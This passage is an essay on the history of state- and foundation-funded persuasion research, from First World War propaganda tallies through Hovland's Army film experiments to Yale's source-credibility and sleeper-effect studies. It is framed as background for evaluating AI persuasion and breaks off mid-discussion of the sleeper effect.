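# Military-Funded Persuasion Research and the Measurement of AI Persuasion

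## What persuasion research measures and why states began to pay for it

Persuasion research is the study of how communication changes what people believe or do. Universities, advertisers and political campaigns carry it out, and governments and armed forces have paid for parts of it since the First World War. Its newest branch is AI persuasion evaluation, which tests how well, or how readily, an AI model changes beliefs or behaviour. Jones and Bergen (2024) reviewed the early tests in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They concluded that language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, might become powerful tools for political campaigns and fraud, or might add very little because professionals in advertising, politics and government have long worked on the same problem. The older research bears on both possibilities because it records how much effect people's messages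 have had and how often people have overestimated it.

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Harold Lasswell's *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) gives an example. In August 1915 the London *Daily Mirror* printed a photograph that it said showed three German cavalrymen with gold and silver looted from Poland. The photograph came from a Berlin newspaper of June 1914 and showed the winners of an army riding competition holding their cups. A pamphlet that lists only the facts favouring one side is harder to classify, and Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between manipulation and honest argument. The definition of persuasion is also harder to apply to AI, because scholars dispute whether language models have intentions.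 One option is to look instead at what a model was rewarded for in training or instructed to do.

### Measuring an effect

Suppose a health department wants more people to give blood. It selects 10,000 adults and posts a leaflet to 5,000 of them, chosen at random. The other 5,000 are the control group, whose answers show what would have happened without the leaflet. A month later, interviewers ask everyone whether healthy adults ought to give blood. In the leaflet group 44 per cent agree, compared with 40 per cent in the control group. The effect size, meaning how far the message moved people compared with the control group, is 4 percentage points.

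If agreement had stood at 35 per cent before the mailing, a department without a control group would have credited the leaflet with 9 points, although 5 of them came from something else, perhaps news of a train crash. Chance can also produce a difference between groups. If the leaflet has no effect, two randomly drawn groups of 5,000 will seldom differ by more than 2 points, but two groups of 500 will differ by 6 points or more about one time in twenty.

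To compare results from different questions and scales, researchers express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. For a yes-or-no question to which 40 per cent say yes, the SD is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. The leaflet's effect is therefore 0.04 ÷ 0.49, or roughly 0.08 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, 0.08 SD would be 2 points.

Suppose half the leaflets were thrown away unopened. The 4 points are an average over all 5,000 people on the mailing list. This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to a message, including those who never received it. If the leaflet had no effect on people who threw it away unopened, its average effect on those who opened it was 8 points. Both figures are correct. The department needs the smaller one because it paid to mail all 5,000 leaflets, but a firm selling leaflets would prefer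 to quote the larger.

The mailing is a field experiment, a randomized test in or close to the setting where people would ordinarily see the message. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, randomly assign some of them to read the leaflet, and question them about it, usually right away. Nearly everyone assigned the leaflet reads it, and they don't have a month to forget it before they are questioned. Many tests of AI models are survey experiments.

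### From attention to behaviour

A message can succeed at five successive levels. People may notice it, learn something from it, change their opinion, form an intention, and act. The table shows each level for the invented leaflet.

| Rung | What the department checks | Leaflet group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Opened the leaflet | 50% | No leaflet sent | Not applicable |
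| Knowledge | Can name the clinic's opening day | 38% | 20% | 18 points |
| Opinion | Agrees that healthy adults ought to give blood | 44% | 40% | 4 points |
| Intention | Plans to give blood this month | 21% | 19% | 2 points |
| Behaviour | Gives blood this month | 3% | 3% | 0 points |

A department that stopped at the second row would report success even if the clinic had no more blood than before. Success on one rung does not show success on the next, as the US Army found when it tested its "Why We Fight" films in the 1940s. Effects need not shrink at every step, and people can skip rungs. A shopper, for example, may buy whatever the shops stock without weighing an argument for it. The lower rungs cost less to measure, which is one reason so many claims about persuasion rest on them. Measurements on any rung also don't show how the change came about, since a lie and a good reason can both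 produce a change of 4 points.

### Counting pamphlets in the First World War

What a study measures often depends on who funds it. The armed forces usually fund research that is useful to troops or operations. Civilian agencies also spend public money, but they answer to different officials and often address their own citizens. Foundations spend private endowments on purposes their trustees choose, and companies pay for knowledge that helps them sell. Some projects have had several of these funders at once, and some famous work on war propaganda had no military funding.

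The largest American propaganda effort of the First World War was civilian. In 1917 President Woodrow Wilson put George Creel, a journalist, in charge of a Committee on Public Information, which also included the secretaries of state, war and the navy. The committee received $5.6 million from the president's fund and $1.25 million from Congress. The armed forces ran smaller operations. According to Simpson's *Science of Coercion*, a history critical of later military patronage, the War Department had a small section for psychological warfare. This was the military's name for propaganda and related measures meant to influence enemies, allies or civilians. The American army in Europe had its own propaganda section.

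Creel (1920), in *How We Advertised America*, called the committee's work "the world's greatest adventure in advertising" and cited figures to support the claim. The committee had distributed 75 million copies of some thirty booklets in America. Its Four Minute Men, 75,000 volunteers who gave short talks, had made 755,190 speeches in 5,200 communities. These figures measure output, which falls below the first rung of the ladder. The figure for an exhibition in Chicago, which drew two million people in two weeks, does reach the first rung because it measures attendance. Creel also asserted that America had gone from the most misunderstood nation abroad to the most popular, but he had no measurements from before and after, and no comparison between places the committee reached and places it missed. During the same period, the United States had sent two million soldiers across the Atlantic and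 finished on the winning side, which may have improved its reputation independently of the committee's work.

Creel was also an advocate for the committee. Congress had abolished it in June 1919 while its final report was at the printers, and he wrote the book to put its achievements on record. The foreword is a speech that Newton Baker, the Secretary of War and a member of the committee, gave at a dinner for Creel. Baker thanked the committee on behalf of the land forces for making their victory possible. Creel gave the net cost to taxpayers as $4,912,553, but the grants he reports minus the refund he reports come to a million dollars less.

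Lasswell, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reprinted Creel's tally in 1927, cost included, as a summary of the instruments available to a propagandist. He explained that governments had taken up propaganda because a modern war needed civilians to fill the factories, supply recruits and buy bonds, and no state could drill civilians as it drilled soldiers. According to Simpson, by 1933 he was also recommending propaganda as cheaper than violence or bribery. Lasswell was more careful about evidence elsewhere, acknowledging that generalizations about public opinion "stick because they are plausible and not because they are ...". Instead of experiments, he pointed to an "engineering test", meaning the experience of publicity men who had tried to use such ideas. He hoped that someone would find a way to test messages in advance, and his reading list included a new paper by the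 psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the first of a series on how to measure opinions.

Lasswell's closing chapter is much bolder. He granted that the precise effect of propaganda was "largely a matter of surmise" but still ranked it among the most powerful instruments in the modern world. His evidence is a series of episodes: the Italian collapse at Caporetto in 1917, Russia's departure from the war, and the readiness of hungry Germans in 1918 to listen to Wilson. Blockade, defeat and exhaustion affected the same places at the same time, and Lasswell himself found it hard to separate their effects from those of propaganda. German agents had failed to raise India or Ireland against the British, and Germany had held out for four years against Allied propaganda. Lasswell argued that this was not a defeat for propaganda, because propaganda also defends, but by that reasoning almost any outcome would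 confirm its power.

Lasswell recognized that some witnesses had an interest in calling propaganda powerful. He observed that defeated countries exaggerate its effects, and German officers were using it to explain how an army they called unbeaten had lost. The victors' propagandists had their own reasons to say propaganda was powerful, so much of the early testimony came from men on both sides who benefited from that claim.

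### From war work to public relations

Edward Bernays, who had worked for Creel's committee, took the belief into business. In 1919 he opened a public relations office whose clients, according to a Macmillan textbook, came to include General Electric, General Motors and the American Tobacco Company. In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) wrote that the "astounding success" of propaganda in the war had shown a perceptive few what they might do with the public mind in peacetime. He treated the success as common knowledge and gave no measurement of it.

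Bernays's main example was a campaign for velvet. American velvet manufacturers faced ruin because their cloth had gone out of fashion, so they paid for a "velvet fashion service". Its agent in Paris persuaded leading dressmakers to use velvet and arranged for titled women to wear it. American buyers saw the gowns in Paris, fashion reporters wrote about them, one department store advertised velvet on French authority, and others copied it. This is a claim about behaviour, the top rung, and it is more interesting than Creel's because the campaign worked by changing what customers saw around them and hardly argued with them. But Bernays gives no sales figures and no estimate of how fashion would have changed without the campaign. He did admit limits, since he thought nobody could bring back the old-style corset and that it was futile to push a basically unsound product.

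It is unclear how much Bernays contributed to the wartime success he advertised. Drilled's *Edward Bernays* notes that very little documentation of his war work exists and that he spent decades presenting himself as integral to the committee. The Museum of Public Relations' *Diaghilev's Ballet Russes* quotes a 1987 recording in which he recalled sailing to the Paris peace conference and working on Wilson's Fourteen Points to win the war and lower the enemy's morale, although the fighting was over by the time of the conference. By the end of the 1920s, an official, a scholar and a publicist had each declared war propaganda powerful, but none of them had cited a controlled test of it.

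### Rockefeller money in the 1930s

The American government paid for propaganda during the First World War but did not go on to fund research into it. The War Department closed its propaganda sections in 1918, and Simpson found that by 1941 only one officer on its General Staff had any experience of psychological warfare. Psychologists still benefited from their war service, which ranged from testing recruits to devising propaganda. Joy Rohde, in an essay for the Stimson Center, writes that it brought the discipline new laboratories and posts, while membership of the American Psychological Association nearly quadrupled in fifteen years. Because psychologists had been useful in several ways, that growth is little evidence of whether the propaganda had worked. According to Simpson, the social sciences had almost no federal support in the later 1930s, and companies paid mostly for marketing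 studies that they kept private.

The Rockefeller Foundation filled the gap, at first with education in mind. A 1934 law had left commercial networks in control of American radio. John Marshall, a foundation officer, hoped that research on listeners would convince the networks that serious programmes need not cost them money. In 1937 the foundation began to fund the Princeton Radio Research Project under Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian émigré psychologist. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *War of the Worlds* summarises the project's questions as ranging from who listens, and when, to what effects listening has. The grant was worth more than $1 million in 2021 prices.

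The project had foundation money but also depended on the radio industry, as Pooley (2021) shows in *Data dependencies and funding prospects*. The broadcaster CBS supplied data, and its research director, Frank Stanton, was one of the project's associate directors. The foundation's terms confined the work to audiences within the existing commercial system. When James Rorty, a critic of advertising, kept interviewing radio commentators about their side of the business, Lazarsfeld cut him off. Marshall made renewal of the grant conditional on the departure of the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who had criticized commercial radio more fundamentally. Pooley concludes that the researchers and their non-commercial patron censored themselves, without anyone needing to falsify a result, because they thought some questions would put data and future funds at risk.

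The project's findings gave little support to the belief that media were powerful. According to Pooley (2023), in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, educational programmes mostly reached people who were already educated, while the intended listeners chose lighter programmes. Lazarsfeld concluded that broadcasts needed help from face-to-face persuasion. In 1940 his team studied voters in Ohio during the presidential campaign and found that few changed their minds and that the mass media chiefly reinforced what people already thought. Even this study was not a controlled test, because the team had no randomly chosen group of voters whom the campaign could not reach.

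After Germany invaded Poland in 1939, Marshall brought together several dozen social scientists, including Lasswell and Lazarsfeld, to study propaganda when the Roosevelt administration could not do so openly. Their confidential 1940 report called for research into "the means by which leadership can secure consent". One participant, Donald Slesinger, objected that the group was answering dictatorship by force with "dictatorship-by-manipulation", and he soon lost influence. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Support for Communications Media in the 1930s and 1940s* describes how the foundation funded teams at Princeton and Stanford to monitor foreign shortwave broadcasts, and scholars at the New School in New York to analyse German radio. The government soon created its own monitoring service, and the work became more important when the country entered the war.

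The US government began funding persuasion research on a larger scale after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Pooley reports that the Treasury, the Department of Agriculture, the Office of War Information and the Army's Research Branch hired Lazarsfeld's office to help measure and improve their campaigns. The Army was the best placed of these agencies to run an experiment, because it could order some units to watch a film and not show it to others.

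## The US Army's tests of the "Why We Fight" films

Early in 1942 General George C. Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make films explaining to recruits why they were fighting. Capra produced seven, each about 50 minutes long, under the title "Why We Fight". They combined newsreels, extracts from foreign propaganda films, animated diagrams, music and a few acted scenes. *Why We Fight and The Focused Interview* (Girona and Gimeno Torrent, 2015) describes the films as basing an emotional appeal on factual argument. *Film and Motivation* (Cardwell, 1991), a study written at the Army War College, reports that every soldier had to watch the films in training. The films later reached war workers and the general public.

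The War Department expected the films to teach recruits facts about the war, the enemy and the Allies, and expected those facts to change opinions in ways that made men readier to accept military life and its sacrifices. A directive from Marshall's office listed six aims, all of them beliefs or feelings: belief in the cause, awareness that the job would be tough, confidence in the American forces, confidence in the Allies, resentment of the enemy, and belief that victory could bring a better world order.

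### Hovland's Experimental Section

The Experimental Section of the Research Branch, which belonged to the War Department's Information and Education Division, was responsible for testing whether the films worked. Samuel Stouffer, a sociologist on leave from the University of Chicago, led the branch's professional staff. He recruited Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist of about thirty known for his laboratory experiments on learning. According to *Carl Iver Hovland*, a memoir by his former student Shepard, Hovland headed the section from 1942 to 1945 and guided about fifteen researchers.

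Most of Hovland's staff were psychologists, while a sister section of mainly sociologists ran large surveys of soldiers' attitudes. The consultants included Paul Lazarsfeld, who had directed the Rockefeller-funded radio project. Stouffer wrote in the opening chapter of *The American Soldier* (Stouffer, Suchman and colleagues, 1949) that the branch existed to do a "practical engineering job", not a scientific one. Commanders wanted facts they could use, on subjects as small as which kind of hut men preferred in Alaska.

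Hovland and two members of his section, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, later published the film research in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). They explain in the preface that the section's main task was to evaluate its own division's programmes. Soon after Pearl Harbor, it compared documentary films with the Army's existing lectures on the background to the war, then tested the first four "Why We Fight" films. Other parts of the War Department, which lacked researchers of their own, also sent requests. The Surgeon General's office wanted to know which enemy weapons frightened veterans most, the paratroop school at Fort Benning asked when trainees should first jump from a practice tower, and the Military Training Division ordered studies of its training films.

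### Testing "The Battle of Britain"

The researchers studied "The Battle of Britain" in the most detail. It presents the German bombing of 1940 as preparation for an invasion, shows the Royal Air Force defeating the attack, and argues that British resistance gave the United States time to prepare. The film mainly served the fourth of the Army's six aims, confidence in the Allies. Lowery and De Fleur (1983) describe the test in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* and reprint some of the researchers' tables.

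The researchers assigned whole companies, rather than individual men, to see the film or go without it. They used Army records to pair companies with similar ages, regions of birth and test scores, so that the film and control groups would start out alike. Assigning whole companies suited the training timetable and kept most of the men who had seen the film apart from those who had not. But men in one company share officers, barracks and rumours, so 4,200 men in matched companies provide less information than 4,200 men drawn individually. Matching is also weaker than random assignment, because two companies can be similar in age and schooling but differ in something nobody recorded.

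About 4,200 men took part, and half of them saw the film. At two camps, 3,000 men answered one questionnaire before the film and another afterwards. The other 1,200 answered only afterwards, which avoided the risk that a first questionnaire would alert them to the subject. The second questionnaire came a week after the film, so men had to remember what they had seen.

The researchers hid the purpose of the test, because a soldier who knew that the Army was checking whether a film had raised his morale might have given the answer he thought the Army wanted. They told the men that they were running a general survey of how soldiers felt about the war, and they mixed unrelated questions with those that mattered. Platoons of about 50 filled in the forms in their mess halls, with no officers present and no names on the papers. To explain why men had to answer twice, the researchers said they had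 revised the survey, and they printed "REVISED" in large type on the second version. The promise of anonymity meant only that they did not ask for names, since they matched each man's two forms by his handwriting and by details such as age and schooling.

This was a field experiment, because the men saw the film in the setting the Army had made it for. Attendance was mandatory, so the intent-to-treat effect was almost the same as the effect on those who watched.

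### Knowledge, opinion and willingness to fight

The table shows how the groups answered five questions.

| Answer | Kind of question | Film group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bombers missed British planes on the ground because the British had scattered them around the airfields | Knowledge | 78% | 21% | 57 points |
| Germany bombed Britain in order to invade and conquer it | Opinion | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
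| Germany would have conquered Britain but for determined British resistance | Opinion | 70% | 48% | 22 points |
| The Allies should insist on unconditional surrender | Motivation | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve at home | Motivation | 41% | 38% | 3 points |

The film's effect on the question about scattered planes was about 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which is very large for a single viewing. Its effects on the two opinion questions were about 0.3 and 0.4 SD, and its effect on willingness to go overseas was about 0.06 SD. The other questions followed the same pattern. Men who had seen the film did much better on all the factual questions, while the differences on questions about resentment of the enemy were only one to four points.

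The film also did little to achieve its main aim. The share of men who thought the British were doing all they could to win the war was seven points higher in the film group, and several other questions about the British showed gaps of two or three points. Lowery and De Fleur say a difference of six points is needed to rule out chance. Only the seven-point gap, the largest of several, met that threshold.

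The three-point difference may reflect a real effect of the film on motivation, since the test could easily have missed a gain of that size. Among 100,000 trainees, such a gain would mean 3,000 more men willing to go overseas. However, the researchers found much the same pattern with the other three films, including a pair that they showed to the same men two days apart, so a large effect on motivation is very unlikely.

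Men with more schooling began with more knowledge and also learned more. On a 29-item test about the films, men with only a grade school education learned about 16 per cent of the items, high school men 37 per cent and college men 54 per cent. Some opinions, however, shifted more among educated men and others more among the less educated. The researchers suggested that men had to find an argument acceptable as well as understand it before it changed their opinions, and that educated men rejected some points that persuaded others.

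### Why the facts did not raise morale

Fewer than one in ten soldiers gave any of the films a poor rating. About 65 per cent of those questioned thought "The Battle of Britain" gave a true picture, 33 per cent thought it basically true but one-sided at times, and 2 per cent thought it untrue. More than a quarter wrote unprompted that its purpose was to raise morale or fighting spirit, and these soldiers still tended to like it. The Army would have counted the film a success on every aim if it had judged it by the audience's approval.

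The researchers' choice of questions is part of the explanation. They based some opinion questions on the conclusions a viewer ought to draw from the film, and wrote others independently of it, to match the Army's aims. In a summary that Lowery and De Fleur quote, the researchers reported some marked effects on the first set and very few on the second. If they had used only the first set, they would have reported that the film was persuasive. A question about why Germany bombed Britain is almost a test of whether the viewer remembers the film's argument, but a question about wanting to fight requires him to apply that argument to his own life.

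Hovland's team also thought that recruits might have picked up the films' general message from newspapers and newsreels before they joined the Army. The control group would then already have heard much of the message, though few of the detailed facts. This could explain why opinions of the British hardly changed, since many men in both groups already held favourable views. It is a weaker explanation for the result on willingness to fight, because 62 per cent of the control group did not choose to go overseas and so could still have been persuaded.

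Motivation may depend on things that a film cannot change. A recruit deciding whether he wanted to fight had to consider his family, his comrades and the chance of being killed, and learning facts such as where the British parked their aircraft did not change any of these. The researchers also considered whether one week was too soon to measure the film's effect. Men questioned nine weeks after the film remembered only about half as many facts as men questioned after one week, but they showed a larger change on more than half of 15 opinion questions. Hovland's later programme at Yale investigated this puzzle. The data show that the second step of the War Department's plan failed, but they do not directly prove any of these explanations.

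### One side of the argument or both

The film tests compared men who had seen a whole film with men who had not, so they could not show which part of a film caused its effects. In 1945 the researchers wrote their own messages and changed one feature at a time. Producers of Army programmes had long argued about whether a persuasive message should mention opposing arguments. Some thought that doing so would only raise doubts. Others replied that men who disagreed would be rehearsing those arguments anyway, and would resent a speaker who ignored them. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints the chapter in which Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield reported their test of this question.

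Army leaders feared that optimism about an early end to the war against Japan was harming morale, and they had ordered programmes to explain how much fighting remained. The team prepared two recorded radio talks, both concluding that the Pacific war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided talk lasted about 15 minutes and covered Japan's army, its stockpiles, its people's determination and the distances involved. The two-sided talk repeated all of this and added about four minutes on American strengths and Japanese weaknesses, such as Japan's shipping losses. It did not give both cases equal time or make the strongest possible case for a short war.

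In the first week of April 1945, the researchers surveyed eight companies in training. The next week they chose platoons at random from each company. Eight platoons heard the one-sided talk during their weekly orientation hour, eight heard the two-sided talk, and eight heard neither. The men answered a second questionnaire straight away, supposedly to tell the producers what they thought of the programme. Because many men missed one session or the other, the analysis covered only 625 men, with 214 for each talk and 197 in the control group.

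Both talks worked about equally well. According to Lowery and De Fleur, the share of men expecting the war to last more than a year and a half rose from 37 to 59 per cent after the one-sided talk and from 38 to 59 per cent after the two-sided one. In the control group it fell from 36 to 34 per cent. Differences between the talks appeared when the researchers divided the men by initial opinion and schooling. For each group they calculated a net change, the percentage who lengthened their estimate by at least half a year minus the percentage who shortened it by at least that much, and then subtracted the net change in the control group.

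| Group | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk | Two-sided minus one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war | 36 | 48 | +12 |
| Expected a long war | 52 | 23 | −29 |
| Did not finish high school | 46 | 31 | −15 |
| Finished high school | 35 | 49 | +14 |
| Did not finish, expected a short war | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Did not finish, expected a long war | 64 | −3 | −67 |
| Finished, expected a short war | 30 | 44 | +14 |
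| Finished, expected a long war | 39 | 54 | +15 |

In the last four rows, the two-sided talk did better in every group except men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. That group accounts for both cases in the first four rows where the one-sided talk did better. The first four rows alone suggest giving both sides to educated people and opponents, and one side to supporters and people with less schooling, but the last four make that rule look much less secure.

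The group was also small. About half the men had not finished high school and about a quarter expected a long war, so if the two were unrelated, the group contained roughly 27 men for each talk. The researchers warned that results for such small groups were unstable, although they calculated that chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred times. That calculation is less reassuring when a team has compared several groups and attention goes to the largest difference. The two-sided talk's advantage among men who expected a short war rests on about three times as many people as the result for those who expected a long one.

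Another problem was that men who heard the two-sided talk were more likely to notice an important omission. Neither talk mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no position on it. Less than a week before the men heard the talks, the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked which important facts were missing, 23 per cent of those who heard the two-sided talk named Soviet help, compared with 13 per cent of those who heard the one-sided talk. Among optimists who had been counting on that help, only 37 per cent thought the two-sided talk did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53 per cent for the one-sided talk. Optimists who were not counting on it slightly preferred the two-sided talk.

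Hovland's team concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides loses credibility by leaving out any important argument the audience knows. The evidence for this is reasonably good, but the evidence that the omission also reduced opinion change is weaker. The two-sided talk had a 7-point advantage among optimists who counted on Soviet help and a 16-point advantage among the others, but with about 70 to 85 men in each group, chance could easily explain the difference.

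The forecast in both talks was also wrong. Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after the fighting ended in Europe. The talks had relied on official material and on what most military experts believed, and the researchers had no reason to know about the atomic bomb. But the talks had moved more than a fifth of their listeners towards a false forecast. An experiment of this kind measures how much people's opinions change, but not whether they become more accurate.

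### Comparing one medium with another

War Department agencies repeatedly asked which medium worked best. One study compared a 43-minute film about map reading with a 50-minute presentation of still pictures and a live lecture. On a map-reading test, men who had seen neither averaged 39.5 per cent, those who had seen the film 46.6 per cent, and those who had seen the still pictures 48.2 per cent. The film had no advantage over the cheaper alternative, but this result alone does not show that the Army should have stopped making training films.

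The Social Science Research Council, which supports academic research, explained the researchers' objection when it announced their book in June 1949. A fair comparison of media needs a sizeable sample of products from each medium, for the same reason that it needs a sample of people. The map-reading study had 253 men in each group, enough for a fairly good estimate of how soldiers would respond to those two presentations, but it had only one film and one set of pictures. The film may have been unusually dull or the lecturer unusually clear. Testing another 10,000 soldiers would not have settled this, because they would have seen the same film or the same pictures.

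A better test would compare perhaps twenty films with twenty sets of still pictures, on a range of subjects, to see whether the difference between the media was large relative to the variation within each medium. Without such a sample, the researchers regarded comparisons of media mainly as a source of ideas for further study.

The same caution applies to their other results. The "Why We Fight" tests covered four films from one series, so they do not prove that no film could make soldiers more willing to fight. The experiment on one-sided and two-sided arguments used one pair of talks on one subject. The talks were nearly identical apart from the added arguments, so the researchers knew what had caused any difference, but they did not know whether the added arguments would help as much on another subject.

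The announcement also reported that the researchers got more practical advice from experiments on a single feature than from the evaluations of particular programmes that agencies had mostly requested. Producers could apply findings about a feature to their next film, instead of only learning how a finished film such as "The Battle of Britain" had done. In one such experiment, the researchers had the audience take an active part in learning the material. This helped most when the men were less able, motivation was low and the material was hard, and it made almost no difference to able, motivated men learning something easy.

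### The limits of a captive audience

Few later researchers have had as much control over their subjects. Hovland's team could decide who saw a film and when, did not need volunteers, had access to each man's records and hardly had to worry about cost. These conditions made comparisons between groups unusually reliable. They also removed the most common reason messages fail, which is that people ignore them. Radio listeners in the 1930s had avoided educational programmes when lighter ones were available, but recruits had to watch the films. The large gains in knowledge therefore show what a well-made film can teach a captive audience, but they are a poor guide to how much it would teach civilians who could leave. Hovland himself discussed this gap between experiments and everyday life in 1959.

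It is harder to say how having a captive audience affected the results on motivation. The films had the men's attention and little competition from other media in the camps, yet they barely changed willingness to fight. This makes it less likely that similar films would have produced large changes among people free to look away. But going overseas was a matter of life and death for these men, and a film that cannot alter such a decision might still influence what someone buys or how they vote. The men were also young and newly drafted, so they do not represent Americans in general.

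Even the motivation questions covered only what a man would prefer to do, and the Army did not let him choose. The film tests did not measure whether men who had seen "The Battle of Britain" later fought harder, obeyed orders more readily or deserted less often. Lowery and De Fleur also point out that the researchers did not study relationships among the soldiers, although these may have mattered more than anything in the films.

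### Publishing the results

Hovland's section belonged to the division for which Capra had made the films, so it had reasons to report favorable results. Several things made unfavorable results easier to publish. Hovland's team had not made the films, unlike George Creel, who had judged his own work after the First World War. By 1949 the war was over, and the authors were civilians whose careers depended on the opinion of other scientists. Some of the results were also favorable, since they showed that film could teach facts quickly to a great many people.

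The division's director, Major General Frederick Osborn, also had a use for honest research. He recalled in his foreword to Stouffer and colleagues that the Army gave little weight to his division's opinions but took them seriously when studies supported them. He used the research to defend his policies before Congress and the press. A research branch that praised everything would soon have lost its value for that purpose. Osborn was writing to celebrate the branch, so he may have overstated the Army's open-mindedness, but the unflattering figures did appear in print.

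After the war, the Army gave the Social Science Research Council the branch's declassified reports and punched-card data. Osborn wrote that the Army exercised no control over the conclusions, and the War Department disclaimed responsibility for them in the front of each volume. Hovland and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, for preparing the books. The Council named a second funder, a trustees' committee associated with a joint Army and Navy committee on welfare and recreation. So the Army paid for the experiments, and private money paid for part or most of the book.

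The arrangement was not fully independent. Osborn chaired the council's special committee for the series, and Hovland and Stouffer were members. The authors also chose which studies to publish, selecting those of general scientific interest and leaving most of the others in Washington as reports and punched cards for qualified researchers. Nothing in their account suggests that they picked favourable results, and the prominence they gave to the films' failure to raise morale is evidence that they did not.

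Neither Osborn's foreword nor the preface to the film volume mentions any decision about the films that resulted from the tests. The Army did act on other work by the Research Branch. The Branch's researchers devised the points system that decided which soldiers went home first at the end of the war, and they based the weights on what soldiers said they considered fair. The film results were harder to act on than these findings about what soldiers wanted, because they showed that a programme already in use was not doing its main job. This was especially so because the films were plainly succeeding as lessons in recent history.

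In May 1968, during the Vietnam War, two Army offices asked the Human Resources Research Office, an Army contractor, for another study of whether the programme for informing troops was effective. In *A Plan for the Study of Influence Processes in Military Organizations*, written for the project, Holmes (1969) summarized the wider question as "how best to control attitudes". He quoted a review that called it a major finding of the Second World War that American soldiers fought less for ideology than to avoid letting their comrades down. Holmes still thought the Army should keep trying to influence attitudes unless overwhelming evidence showed this was worthless. By that standard, a film's failure to raise morale was not a reason to stop making such films. Holmes's employer stood to carry out the research he was proposing.

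## The Yale programme, the sleeper effect and advertising

After the war Hovland returned to Yale University, recruited several of his Army researchers and set up a programme on communication and attitude change. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to fund it until his death in 1961, and according to Shepard it supported more than thirty colleagues and students. The Army no longer chose the research questions, and the foundation had no films of its own to defend. But Hovland had close ties to the foundation. He advised it as a consultant, and Leland DeVinney, who had worked with him in wartime Washington, later became its director of social science. These ties may have made the funding easier to renew, but nothing in Shepard's memoir suggests that they affected any result.

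### One feature at a time

Hovland's researchers kept the method of the wartime radio talks and changed one feature of a message at a time, such as the reputation of its source, the order of its arguments or how frightening it was. They also compared audiences, such as people who already agreed with a message and people who did not. Those comparisons are weaker evidence of cause because researchers cannot assign people's existing opinions at random.

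In the encyclopedia entry *Hovland, Carl I.*, Irving Janis (1968) recalls that Hovland encouraged his colleagues to study whichever features interested them. Janis was an insider who had belonged to both the wartime and Yale teams, and his account is admiring. The Yale group published a general volume, *Communication and Persuasion*, in 1953 and four more specialised ones by 1961.

### Trusted and distrusted sources

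In one of the programme's best-known experiments, Yale students read identical articles attributed to different sources. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes how the researchers hid the experiment's purpose from an advanced history class. The students first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey, which also asked them to rate the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Five days later Hovland came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets, saying he needed live data for a talk about communication.

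Each booklet contained four articles, on whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its source. Every student read two articles from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones. The submarine article, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the class had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 per cent had rated trustworthy. The researchers also wrote two versions of every article, with opposite conclusions, and ensured that either source could plausibly have written either version.

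The students answered questions straight away and again, without warning, four weeks later. Attendance was voluntary, and only 61 of the 223 students came to all three sessions. Each of those 61 read four articles, so the main analysis covers 244 readings, half for each kind of source. The table shows the percentage of readings after which the student moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the percentage after which the student moved away from it.

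| Source | Immediately | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| Distrusted | 6.6 | 14.0 |

The first gap, of 16 points, would seldom arise by chance. Students answered 82 per cent of factual questions correctly when they distrusted the source and 84 per cent when they trusted it, so distrust seems to have affected what they accepted rather than what they learned. The gap varied widely by topic. Oppenheimer's net gain was 36 points and *Pravda*'s was zero, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source, so they could not tell whether trust had increased the articles' influence or distrust had reduced it.

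### How the sleeper effect became established

After four weeks the source no longer made much difference. Hovland and Weiss connected this with the puzzle from the Army film tests, in which some changes of opinion had grown over nine weeks. Hovland's wartime team had named this delayed increase the "sleeper effect" and offered several explanations. The explanation that lasted was that soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda, then remembered its message but forgot its source. The Army test could not check this, because all the men in the film group had seen the film from the same source.

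The Yale experiment varied the source, and its results contradicted the simplest version of the explanation, that people forget where a message came from. After four weeks, more than half of the students could still name the sources they distrusted. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people still know who wrote an article but no longer think of the writer when the subject comes up. In 1953 Hovland and his student Herbert Kelman reminded some participants of a distrusted source just before the later questionnaire, and Janis reports that the delayed gain then disappeared, as they had predicted.

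The evidence was weaker than this account suggests. The gain for distrusted sources, from 6.6 to 14.0, amounts to a net nine readings out of 122. Hovland and Weiss calculated that chance would produce their result about once in a thousand times, but they were testing the difference between the gain for distrusted sources and the loss for trusted ones. If the trusted sources had fallen to 12.3 while the distrusted ones stayed at 6.6, the gap would still have shrunk by almost 11 points, even if no students had been persuaded late.

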